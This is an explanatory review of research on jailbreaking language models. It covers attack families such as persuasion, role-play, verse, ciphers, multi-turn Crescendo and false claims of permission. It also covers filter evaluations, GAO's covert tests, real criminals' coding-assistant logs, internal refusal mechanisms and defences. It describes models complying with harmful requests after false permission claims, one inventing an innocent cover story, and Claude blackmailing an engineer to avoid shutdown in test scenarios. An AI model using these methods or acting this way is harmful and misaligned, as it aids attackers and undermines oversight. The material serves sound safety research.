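Retries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses at random, then after 50 attempts it will report a false success for about 39% of the requests that the model refused all 50 times. Results that count the best of many attempts therefore need a more accurate judge than results from single attempts.

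### Compliance without useful help

A model can comply with a harmful request and still give a vague or wrong answer. The StrongREJECT benchmark (Souly and colleagues, 2024) therefore scores answers on how specific and convincing they are. According to the summary in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), many published jailbreaks drew answers that complied in form but were worse than the model would give to a harmless request. When Souly and colleagues applied jailbreaks to ordinary exam questions, scores fell, so some jailbreaks make a model less capable even when it has no reason to refuse.

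A convincing answer can still be wrong, and few judges, human or machine, have the expertise to check instructions for a weapon. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got round this by making models refuse questions with known answers. They instructed or fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models to refuse mathematics or biology. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they had another model reword school mathematics problems to be about subjects such as bombs and drug trafficking, which was enough to make Claude refuse most of them. They then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and marked the answers. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of accuracy lost:

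jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ original accuracy

The calculation leaves out refusals, so it measures only the quality of the answers that a jailbreak obtains.

Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of the school mathematics problems. PAIR cut its accuracy by up to 91%, which implies that as few as about 8% of the jailbroken answers were correct. Some of that loss may have come from PAIR garbling the questions as it rewrote them. Many-shot jailbreaking largely preserved the model's accuracy. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and a related attack called TAP got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. Across the attacks, Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between the success rate and the loss of accuracy, so a high success rate is weak evidence that the answers are good.

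They also found that larger Llama models lost about as much accuracy to jailbreaks as smaller ones. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic found large differences among newer models. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harmless questions from five biology benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%.

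The two studies used different attacks, which may explain much of the disagreement. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks in the newer study hid the request in a cipher, and Haiku 4.5 often failed to decode the harder ones. The earlier study used no ciphers. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking for the answer with each jailbreak, as a determined attacker might, and reported the best result.

Their results for attacks without ciphers are more relevant to jailbreaks in ordinary language. For the representative role-play and injected-instruction attacks they plotted, the loss of accuracy fell to single digits from Claude Sonnet 4 onwards. Longer jailbreaks generally reduce accuracy more, so a short claim of authority probably reduces it very little. The effect of verse is harder to predict, because the model has to work out the request from the poem, and the collection included no poems.

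The 7.7% figure may make jailbroken answers look better than they are. All the benchmarks were multiple-choice, so a model could earn some marks by guessing, which would not help it write a long set of instructions. The loss was also greater on questions that required more reasoning, averaging 21.8% across all the models on the benchmark that demanded the most and 12.0% on the one that demanded the least. In a preliminary test on a longer task using tools, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40%. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless advise developers not to rely on this loss as a safeguard. That seems right, because the strongest automated attack they tried usually got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers and made Opus 4.6 lose only 2% of its accuracy.

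### Published attacks against added filters

Anthropic's current classifiers stopped most of the 28 jailbreaks, which a test of the model alone would not show. Xin and colleagues studied the effect of content filters more broadly in a paper that the Association for Computational Linguistics published in July 2026. They checked whether six filters would have caught the prompts or the responses in ten published attacks, using 417 harmful requests and seven models, all from 2024 or earlier.

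PAIR, TAP and AdvPrompter use a language model to write prompts, while AutoDAN and Adaptive search for effective wording by trial and error. DeepInception builds nested fictional scenes, ReNeLLM rewords a request and places it in a scenario, DrAttack splits the request into pieces, and CodeChameleon disguises it as a programming task. The tenth attack, Crescendo, works gradually over multiple turns.

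Xin and colleagues concluded that at least one filter could detect nearly every attack. They also ran the filters on the plain harmful requests and on 417 harmless requests about similar subjects:

| Filter | Harmless requests flagged | Plain harmful requests caught | Crescendo samples missed (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation API | 5% | 77% | 23% |
| Llama Guard | 6% | 96% | 4% |
| InjecGuard | 6% | 47% | 48% |
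| GradSafe | 12% | 97% | 3% |
| o3 (a general reasoning model) | 14% | 99% | 1% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 0% |

PromptGuard flagged every harmless request, so catching nearly every attack doesn't show that it can tell the two apart. This weakens the headline conclusion, but the results for o3 are better evidence for it. o3 missed at most 6% of the samples from any of the eight attacks tried on GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. But it also flagged 14% of the harmless requests, and it took about seven seconds per conversation, compared with about 0.03 seconds for Llama Guard, and cost about one US cent each time.

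The samples that the filters missed include attacks that failed anyway, so the miss rates are not attack success rates. Crescendo succeeded against GPT-4o 43% of the time without a filter. OpenAI's moderation API missed 23% of the samples, so with it the success rate could have been at most 23%. Some published numbers also contradict each other. For PAIR against GPT-4 Turbo, the same API reportedly flagged 57% of the prompts, which would leave at most 43% to pass both stages, but the reported figure is 50%. Small differences between the filters therefore deserve little weight.

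The false-alarm rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers chose harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, such as one for a tutorial on the history of bomb technology. Still, people with legitimate work on dangerous subjects do send requests like these. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* describes how, in July 2026, the main cloud model used by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, refused to analyse forensic data during a breach. Talos, Cisco's threat research group, calls this disadvantage for defenders a "safety penalty".

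The attacks in the study were also fairly easy for a filter to catch. Their inventors had mostly designed them to defeat a model's safety training, and the researchers' budget did not allow many attempts. A person who sees that a filter has blocked a message can change the next one.

### Four covert tests of finished products

Covert tests by GAO, the US congressional auditor, show that persistent people can bypass the safeguards on finished products. In spring 2026, its investigators randomly assigned ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to one of two scenarios, a bomb attack or an attack on the electrical grid. Every product's safeguards responded at some point, for instance by refusing, removing information or suspending an account. GAO reports that its investigators bypassed them each time with common techniques and got a detailed attack plan from each product in less than 12 hours.

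GAO checked the plans more thoroughly than most jailbreak researchers check model answers. The investigators did their own research, carried out surveillance and interviewed experts, including a bomb squad commander, according to ABC News. They judged all four plans feasible. The jailbreaks may have made the answers less accurate, but they were still good enough to concern specialists.

These results are compatible with those of Xin and colleagues, because a filter may catch most individual attempts and still fail against someone who has hours to find one that works. The GAO figure of four out of four counts whole campaigns, each of which could include many refused prompts, so it cannot be compared with a success rate per message.

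Four campaigns are also too few to estimate a success rate. If the true rate were only 47%, all four would still succeed about one time in 20. GAO tested each product once and did not disclose which product gave which plan, so the tests can't be used to rank the companies. All four companies told GAO that they had since improved their models and safeguards.

The information in the plans was not new, but GAO is concerned that the products assembled it within hours, when the same work might otherwise take weeks or months. It also notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. How much a chatbot helps a real attacker depends on what that person could have found and pieced together with a search engine. Nikolić and colleagues say jailbreak research often leaves this comparison unclear.

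### What real attackers typed

GAO's investigators were professionals running a test, whereas Talos has studied prompts typed by actual criminals. It used logs the criminals left on computers running coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers had accidentally exposed the logs online.

In *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, Cisco Talos reports that users mostly just claimed to have permission, often by saying they owned the equipment involved. Others described the work as a security competition or part of a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting security flaws. Some split a risky job across several sessions and files, or wrote standing approvals into the notes the assistant read before each task. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate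 tricks.

A claim of permission is particularly hard for a model to handle in computer security, because the same request may be legal or criminal depending on who owns the target. The model cannot check ownership from the conversation, and refusing everyone would also block defenders. The logs may therefore be weak evidence of how models respond to requests that no permission would make acceptable, such as help with a biological weapon.

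One user was building a system to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses. The model first warned that the plan was close to phishing because the recipients had not signed up. The user then claimed that the addresses belonged to former members of their own website. The model accepted this, withdrew its objection entirely and made up an innocent explanation for file names that suggested otherwise. Talos found evidence that the user's claim was false.

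In another case, the user said they were testing their home network's defences against attacks that flood a target with traffic. The model wrote the basic software, then objected repeatedly as it became clear that the user was directing nearly 2,000 Android TVs. A benchmark that graded only the model's last response would have recorded a refusal.

Cisco Talos concludes that guardrails gave little protection across models and platforms. The logs are good evidence that simple claims often work, but they can't be used to calculate a success rate because the report has no count of all the harmful requests the models received. Talos also could study only people who were careless enough to expose their logs, and anyone who gave up after an initial refusal would have left little to find.

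Novice attackers got tools that worked but had few functions, and they struggled to repair or improve them, while experienced users built far more capable systems. When one model refused a user's request, the user switched to an uncensored model, which completed the task.

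## Why safety training leaves these gaps

A false claim of permission, a fictional character and a poem can all get past the same safety training, although they have little in common as writing. In the best-known explanation, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how developers train chat models: competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

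Competing objectives arise because a chat model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals rarely conflict in ordinary use, so an attacker has to construct a case where they do. One attack tells the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The instruction looks harmless, so the model tends to follow it, and a refusal would be a very unlikely continuation of that opening.

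Mismatched generalization happens because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model can therefore learn to follow instructions in a code or a rare language without learning to refuse harmful ones written that way.

### Thirty methods and three models

Wei and colleagues tested 30 prompting methods, including controls, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all from 2023. Their main set was 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing, so the developers had already worked on examples like these. They labelled the responses by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a success, whatever its quality.

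GPT-4 answered one of the 32 plain requests and Claude answered none. The most effective methods combined several tricks and succeeded on 94% of the requests against GPT-4 and 84% against Claude. For every request, at least one method worked on each model. In a second test with 317 new requests, at least one of three methods worked on 96% of the requests for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude.

The controls give some support to the idea of competing objectives. Asking GPT-4 to begin with cheerful agreement worked on about seven of the 32 requests, while asking it to begin with a neutral greeting worked on about two. Rules against the usual wording of a refusal worked on eight, and the same rules reversed worked on none. These numbers are small, but the second difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

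The best evidence for mismatched generalization came from requests written in a common text encoding. GPT-4 answered 34% of them, while GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, mostly because it could not decode them. The more capable model was easier to break this way because it had a skill that its safety training did not cover.

This is partly why Wei and colleagues did not expect scale alone to help. A larger model has more skills, and attackers can combine them, so safety training must cover more cases. More data and parameters also leave competing objectives in place, since the conflict comes from what training rewards. The training method behind InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, penalised the model for moving too far from its pretrained version, which created a trade-off between safety and plausible text.

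Scale did help against role-play. The strongest role-play prompt worked on 97% of requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% against the larger GPT-4. It never worked against Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play. That training blocked role-play attacks, but other methods still worked. It also made Claude somewhat less useful to ordinary users, since Claude refused even a harmless control request inside the same role-play prompts.

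Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter cannot detect a harmful request written in an encoding it is unable to decode.

Their account remains useful for sorting attacks, but it is less well established as an explanation. They had no access to the models' training data or internal activity, so they could confirm it only indirectly. The two categories are also broad enough to fit almost any attack after it has worked. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the account a prominent hypothesis and describes the specific reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood.

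### Where the four families fit

Each of the four families can use both weaknesses, though in different proportions:

| Family | Competing objectives | Mismatched generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | The main route: a social cue or a reason strengthens the pull to help | Some appeals also make the request look less harmful |
| Step-by-step requests | The model's earlier answers make another answer the natural continuation | No single message looks like the harmful requests in safety training |
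| Role-play | A refusal would break character or spoil the scene | The request appears as dialogue or plot, not as a question |
| Unusual style | A literary task gives the model something legitimate to finish | The main route: the wording is far from a plain request in prose |

The line between competing objectives and mismatched generalization is often unclear. A user who claims to be a doctor gives the model a reason to help, which suggests competing objectives. But the request might also be less dangerous if the claim were true, so the model may have judged the risk to be lower. Verse is also ambiguous. In their paper on tales, Bisconti and colleagues attribute the effect of poetry to mismatched generalization, but they also suggest that models put helpfulness and literary interpretation ahead of safety, which sounds more like competing objectives.

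### A toy model of refusal

A simple formula can show how the two weaknesses combine. It is an illustration only, and the numbers do not come from any real model. Let *h* be the evidence of harm that the model registers in a request, and *c* the pull to comply. The chance of refusal is the logistic function of the difference:

chance of refusal = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(h − c))

| Request | h | c | Chance of refusal |
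|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 3 | 1 | 88% |
| With persuasion | 3 | 2 | 73% |
| In disguise | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Disguised and persuasive | 1 | 2 | 27% |

Persuasion increases a model's tendency to comply but leaves the signs of harm in place, while a disguise such as verse weakens those signs without increasing that tendency. Using both can get the model to usually answer a request it would usually refuse. Similarly, combined attacks were the most successful in Wei and colleagues' tests.

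The formula also shows why a developer can't fix this just by making the model more reluctant to answer. Suppose further training lowers *c* by 1 for every request. The chance of refusing the persuasive request returns to 88%, but the chance of refusing a harmless request with *h* = −2, meaning clear signs of innocence, rises from 5% to 12%. A better fix would raise *h* only for disguised requests, but the model would have to recognise them.

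In a real model, the doctor's claim may change both quantities at once, and the model may not combine them by subtraction. But researchers have found internal signals that behave somewhat like parts of this formula.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families. They recorded each model's internal activity just after it had read a request, then compared harmful requests with harmless ones:

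refusal direction = average activity after harmful requests − average activity after harmless requests

The subtraction gives a different result at each layer and position in the model, so the researchers kept the one that controlled refusal best. When they added it while a model processed harmless requests, the model refused them. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

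The researchers also examined how one optimized string affected a small model, Qwen 1.8B. The refusal direction was strongly active after a harmful request and stayed active when they added a random string of the same length. The optimized string reduced this activity to about the level seen with a harmless request. The parts of the model that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the string.

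This analysis covered one string and one model and did not include persuasion, role-play or verse. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports a similar drop in the refusal direction for jailbreak prompts more generally.

Later research by Wollschläger and colleagues, summarised in *Minionese* (2026), found whole families of directions that can each control refusal, rather than a single one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and similar behaviour, including refusals of hate speech and replies to questions that lacked necessary details. The categories had clearly different directions, but strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or by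 asking for more information.

If different kinds of refusal depend largely on the same mechanism, that may help explain universal jailbreaks, because an attack that weakens this mechanism should work on many subjects without being adapted to each. None of these studies tested that explanation directly. It also leaves open whether the attack stops the model from recognizing harm or from acting on that recognition, because Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction they found might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

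### Recognising harm without refusing

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to distinguish how a chat model represents harmfulness from how it represents refusal. The model reads the user's request, followed by a few formatting markers that show where it ends. The researchers recorded activity in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models at the last piece of the request and again at the last marker, and looked especially at cases where the model had made a mistake.

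Zhao and colleagues report that, at the end of the request, the model's internal states for harmful requests grouped together whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the last marker after the request, the states grouped by whether the model would refuse, so a harmful request it was about to answer looked like a harmless one. The model seemed to represent harm first and refusal slightly later. In Llama 2, the internal directions for harmfulness and refusal barely overlapped, with a similarity of about 0.1.

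To test whether the directions had different effects, the researchers asked models whether a given request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction left it at "No". A reader commenting on the researchers' LessWrong post pointed out that this second result is ambiguous on its own, because "No" was both the correct answer and the one that counted as a refusal. The harmful requests are more informative, because adding the refusal direction to them changed a correct "Certainly" to "No". The direction therefore seems to produce the language of refusal even when that gives the wrong answer about harm. In their reply to the reader, Zhao and colleagues describe the refusal direction's effect as fairly shallow.

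For some jailbreak prompts, including persuasive ones, the harmfulness signal stayed strong while the refusal signal fell. The harmfulness signal inside Qwen2 correctly identified 75% of persuasive jailbreaks as harmful, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. In the toy model's terms, persuasion often left *h* high, and Qwen2 complied anyway. This supports competing objectives as the main explanation for why persuasion works, at least in a small open model.

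*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both signals for three kinds of jailbreak on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The persona prompt "Do Anything Now" suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. An attack that disguised requests as code suppressed both. These two results match persuasion and disguise in the toy model fairly well.

In the third result, PAIR, which rewrites a request until the model answers it, suppressed the harmfulness signal but left the refusal signal active. A model with an active refusal signal should refuse, but these models answered, so the two signals evidently don't capture the whole decision.

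Chua and colleagues also found that the harmfulness signal returned once the models began to write, strongly for the persona prompt and PAIR and more weakly for the code disguise. By then the models had already started to comply. When the researchers trained the models to activate the two signals together, both before and during an answer, average attack success fell to less than a quarter of its previous level. This suggests that the separation between the signals matters, although the training also included ordinary examples of refusal, which may explain some of the improvement.

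### Where role-play breaks the link

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) wrote four role-play prompts, each with a persona, a scenario and instructions, and paired every harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. Across four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the prompts cut average refusal rates from 41–99% to 0–10%.

The researchers then compared the model's internal difference between harmful and harmless requests with and without the role-play, on a scale where 1 is the strength of the difference for plain requests. When role-play removed a refusal, the difference was still 0.75 to 0.80 while the model read the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 just before the answer began. When the model still refused, the difference just before the answer was 0.26 to 0.30. The model still processed the two kinds of request differently as it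 read them, but much less of that information reached the point where it started to answer.

Chowdhury and colleagues also tested every combination of the three parts and found that the persona mattered least. Adding the instructions to a scenario raised harmful compliance by 53.7 percentage points, adding a scenario to the instructions raised it by 38.4, and adding a persona to both raised it by only 12.4. This is some evidence against the view that role-play works mainly by replacing the assistant's character. But the four prompts used professional settings, such as military intelligence and academic threat analysis, and a persona may matter more when the character is explicitly described as having no rules.

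The comparison has a flaw, because adding the role-play also removed the standing instruction to be a helpful assistant from three of the four models. The fourth, Gemma 2, did not lose such an instruction but showed the same internal pattern, so the missing instruction probably does not explain the pattern.

Editing the models' activity at the start of the answer restored refusals, which shows that activity at this point affects whether they refuse. But it also made the models refuse harmless requests, and one such edit raised the rate of these refusals by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports a similar problem with a different jailbreak. Adding the harm direction restored more refusals than adding a random direction of equal size, by 34 and 17 points in two tests, but the random direction also restored some. Some of the restored refusals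 in these experiments may therefore come from disrupting the model in general.

### The first few words of an answer

An earlier paper, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), also suggests that the start of an answer matters. It compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with versions that had only been pretrained. For each token (a word or part of a word) in a harmful answer, it measured how much safety training had changed the model's predictions. Most of the change was in the first few tokens.

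They then gave the pretrained models the opening words of a refusal and let them continue. The models gave far fewer harmful answers, even without any safety training. A large part of safety training therefore seems to consist of getting the first words right, because the model tends to continue in the same direction. If the answer starts with agreement, the same tendency makes a harmful answer more likely.

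This finding helps explain why role-play works, because a model that opens in character has already written something other than a refusal. It also fits the evidence from Crescendo that a model's earlier answers make it more likely to answer again. It explains less about persuasion and verse, which still have to change how the answer starts.

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, may have found the two sides of this conflict inside Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They switched off individual attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier text, during a jailbreak that exploits a model's tendency to continue text. The attack worked more often without certain heads, which they called safety heads, and less often without certain others, which they called continuation heads.

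Strengthening the heads had the opposite effects. On one set of requests, the attack succeeded against Llama 2 16% of the time. Strengthening three safety heads cut this to 4.4%, and strengthening three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%. This is the most direct internal evidence for competing objectives, and the continuation heads are perhaps the closest thing to the toy model's *c*. But the jailbreak relied on placing text outside the user's message, which chat app users normally cannot do, and the researchers limited each response to 32 tokens. It is unknown whether the same heads matter when a user pleads or builds up a request gradually.

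### A shared mechanism for harmful answers

Research on refusal explains how a model can fail to refuse, but not how it produces the harmful answer that follows. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (April 2026), Orgad, Wei and colleagues looked for the parameters that produce such answers in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B.

They collected harmful answers from jailbroken copies of each model and scored every parameter by how much it contributed to those answers. They then set the highest-scoring parameters to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. This changed between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the parameters, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion. The models became much less able to give harmful answers under several strong jailbreaks, and their scores on general tests changed little.

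When the researchers removed parameters they had identified using answers about malware, the models also produced less hate speech and fewer instructions for physical harm. The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks, so writing a harmful answer and understanding why it is harmful seem to depend on largely different parameters.

Orgad and colleagues describe refusal as a gate in front of an ability that safety training leaves in place. This would explain why wording as different as an emotional appeal, a story and a poem can lead to the same harmful answers. Each only needs to get past the gate, without teaching the model anything or switching on a special ability for each subject.

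Safety training seems to gather a model's ability to give harmful answers into fewer parameters without removing it. This ability was easier to separate from ordinary ones in safety-trained models than in models that had only been pretrained. In OLMo 3 7B, whose developers published copies from successive stages of training, the separation grew clearer once training on preferred answers began.

These results are only a partial explanation. The parameters are necessary for many harmful answers but not sufficient, because any fluent answer also depends on the rest of the model. Removing them also made the models more cautious with some harmless requests, including questions about personal finance. Further training on harmful examples largely restored the models' ability to give harmful answers. The study did not test emotional appeals or poems separately, so it shows what different jailbreaks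 may have in common but not how each one works.

### Can a prompt bring out any behaviour?

If safety training makes harmful answers rare without removing the ability to produce them, perhaps some prompt can always bring them out. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) gave a mathematical argument for this in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part:

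P(text) = (1 − α) × P_good(text) + α × P_bad(text)

Here, α is the weight of the bad part, which safety training makes small but not zero. A prompt acts as evidence about which part is writing. If every sentence in the prompt is *r* times as likely to come from the bad part as from the good one, then after *n* sentences:

odds of bad behaviour = α ÷ (1 − α) × r^n

Suppose α is one in a million and each sentence is twice as likely under the bad part as under the rest. After ten such sentences, the chance of bad behaviour is only about 0.1%. After 20 it is about 51%, and after 27 it is over 99%. If training made the bad part a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need only about ten more sentences.

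The conclusion follows from strong assumptions. The model must behave like a mixture of this kind, and the bad part must stay distinguishable from the good one, so that each new sentence adds evidence. The attacker must also be able to make the prompt as long as necessary. Real chat models may not satisfy the first condition. Developers mostly train them on what to write after a user's message, and this could teach a model to become more careful as a prompt grows more suspicious.

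Even if the assumptions hold, the theorem proves only that a suitable prompt exists. It doesn't show how long someone would take to find it or whether the answer would be accurate enough to use. A model that fails in a minute and one that resists skilled testers for weeks could both satisfy the theorem, but the difference matters a great deal for preventing misuse. The theorem also covers only the model, not any safety classifier used with it. A prompt with 27 sentences typical of a malicious writer might work on the model but be very easy for a classifier to catch.

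### Reasoning about the rules

One way to address both weaknesses is to train a model to think about safety rules before it answers. OpenAI did this with its o-series reasoning models, using a method it calls deliberative alignment (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, *Deliberative Alignment*, 2024). The company trained the models on the text of its safety policies and on examples of reasoning that applied them. The models learned to recall the relevant policy and work out what it required in a particular case.

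In principle, reasoning before answering helps with a disguised request because the model can restate a poem in plain words before judging it, which would raise *h* in the toy model. It may also help with persuasion, since the model can identify an appeal to urgency as irrelevant to the rule. The findings on separate harmfulness and refusal signals make this more plausible, because if a model has already detected the harm, reasoning gives it another chance to use that information before it starts to answer.

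Guan and colleagues reported that the method made models more resistant to jailbreaks while also reducing over-refusal, whereas just making a model more reluctant would increase over-refusal. They also found that the models generalized better to unfamiliar kinds of input, a problem Wei and colleagues did not expect scale to fix. In Cisco's tests of Grok 4.1 Fast, multi-turn attacks worked about half as often with reasoning on, which is consistent with these results, although xAI's training may differ from OpenAI's.

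Reasoning models are also vulnerable to these attacks. Persuasion raised compliance in all three reasoning models that Meincke and colleagues tested. Chowdhury and colleagues cite research on role-play in which models complied even though their written reasoning acknowledged the risk. A model can evidently judge a request correctly and still comply, just as it can detect harm internally without refusing.

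According to *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b received deliberative alignment. It still gave many unsafe responses in Icaro Lab's tests of verse and other styles. Shida and colleagues argue that a complicated prompt can use up the reasoning that a model would otherwise devote to safety. Their evidence for this is weak, because they used only 70 prompts on this one model and did not measure how it divided its reasoning.

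### The size of the gap varies

The large differences between providers are probably the strongest evidence that safety training can narrow the gap. In Bisconti and colleagues' experiment with 1,200 machine-written poems, Anthropic's models gave unsafe responses about 5% of the time and DeepSeek's about 72%. All of these models learned from large amounts of human text and were then trained to be helpful, so both weaknesses could arise in any of them. If the weaknesses alone determined the outcome, the results should have been much closer.

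This is compatible with Wei and colleagues' argument that scale alone would not solve the problem, since they did not rule out solving it with better training. The providers have not published enough about their training to show what made the difference. It might be more varied examples of harmful requests, reasoning about policy, or a greater willingness to refuse. Default filters on some programming interfaces could also account for part of it.

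A model can overcome one weakness and still have the other. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted verse well but did much worse when Galisai and colleagues combined other styles with an interpretive task. A model may recognise a harmful request without the trigger words that Sorokoletova and colleagues considered important, yet still answer it because completing a task takes priority.

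## What each kind of fix closes and what it leaves open

A company that says it has patched a jailbreak may mean any of three things. It may have blocked one prompt, such as a published poem, in which case the model may still answer a new poem. It may have blocked a family of attacks, such as all harmful requests in verse, including new poems, but the model may still answer the same request written as a folktale. Or it may have blocked help with one kind of harm, such as chemical weapons, however the user asks for it.

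### Blocking one prompt

The simplest fix is to block messages that closely match known jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added something like this to GPT-3.5 in late 2023, but lightly reworded prompts often still worked.

A filter that blocks known jailbreak prompts stops people who copy them from the internet without changing them. If it requires a close match, it should also cause few false alarms. But it does very little against anyone willing to rewrite the prompt.

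### Retraining on examples of an attack

A developer can instead add examples of the attack to safety training and rely on the model to generalize from them. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo with their past-tense attack. They produced 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests and paired each version with a short refusal. They then mixed these pairs with ordinary conversations in different proportions and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each mixture.

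They tested the copies on 50 other harmful requests, with up to 20 rewordings of each. To measure over-refusal, they used 100 harmless requests on similar subjects:

| Refusals in the added training data | Past-tense attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Stopping the attack was easy, but it was hard to avoid making the model refuse many harmless requests as well. The 2% mixture is perhaps the most useful result, since it cut the attack's success by two thirds and added only three points of over-refusal. Ordinary users would see fewer wrong refusals than the table suggests, because the harmless requests were chosen to resemble harmful ones. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect more data to improve the trade-off.

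Because the test requests were new, the model must have learned something more general than the 394 sentences. But the test used the same kind of rewording as the training, so the result is only weak evidence that the model would also resist a request written as a poem or a story.

A comparison in the same paper shows how a model can resist one family of attacks and not another. According to one judge, ready-made optimized strings worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o. The past-tense attack worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% to GPT-4o. Andriushchenko and Flammarion take this as a sign that newer models can patch known attacks but remain vulnerable to new ones. That may be right, but the strings came from work on a different model, Vicuna, and may have transferred badly to GPT-4o.

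### Turning one example into a thousand

A company can update a separate filter more often than it can retrain a large chat model, but the filter can miss the same attacks the model does. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested OpenAI's o1 models in 2024, the input filters blocked 78% of the plain harmful requests and only 27% of the past-tense ones.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to close such gaps using very few examples of a new jailbreak. When a company notices one, a language model writes many variants that apply the same method to other harmful requests. The company then trains its filter on these variants and on harmless messages.

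The researchers tried this with six attacks, including PAIR, Crescendo, many-shot jailbreaking and ciphers, on GPT-4o and two small open models. They gave the system one example of each attack and generated 1,000 variants of it. Training the filter on these variants cut the average attack success rate by 99.6% for attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% for variants the filter had not seen. Refusals of harmless messages rose only slightly.

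Using all the extra variants cut the average attack success rate to about 1.3%, compared with 12% when the researchers just repeated the original examples.

However, the unseen variants closely resembled the originals. One used the same gradual conversation but put the user's messages in a simple encoding, and another replaced one cipher with a different one. The 93.6% figure is therefore good evidence that the filter can handle modified versions of known methods, but not that it can handle new methods. Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns based on the examples, and tried filters that searched for those patterns. These filters worked well on familiar attacks but lost more of their effect on the variants, so they were closer to blocking individual prompts.

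Rapid response also depends on noticing the attack. Peng and colleagues assumed that the company could identify harmful answers after sending them. If someone needs many conversations to cause harm, the company may have time to respond, but if a single answer is enough, the fix comes too late. The researchers acknowledge this and warn that attackers who know how the system works might design attacks around it.

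### Teaching reasons instead of cases

Training on examples of a failure can fix that failure without fixing its cause. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports this finding from research on Claude's own misbehaviour, not on jailbreaks. In the tests, an AI assistant in a fictional scenario could reach its goal by acting unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

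The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios very similar to the tests, in which the assistant always behaved well. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant's responses also included reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

Training Claude on cases like the tests improved its test results but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate, broader audits, so the model looked safer than it was. A much smaller set of conversations that looked nothing like the tests produced equally good test results. In these, users described their own ethical dilemmas and Claude gave them careful advice. The model trained on this advice also did best on one of the broader audits.

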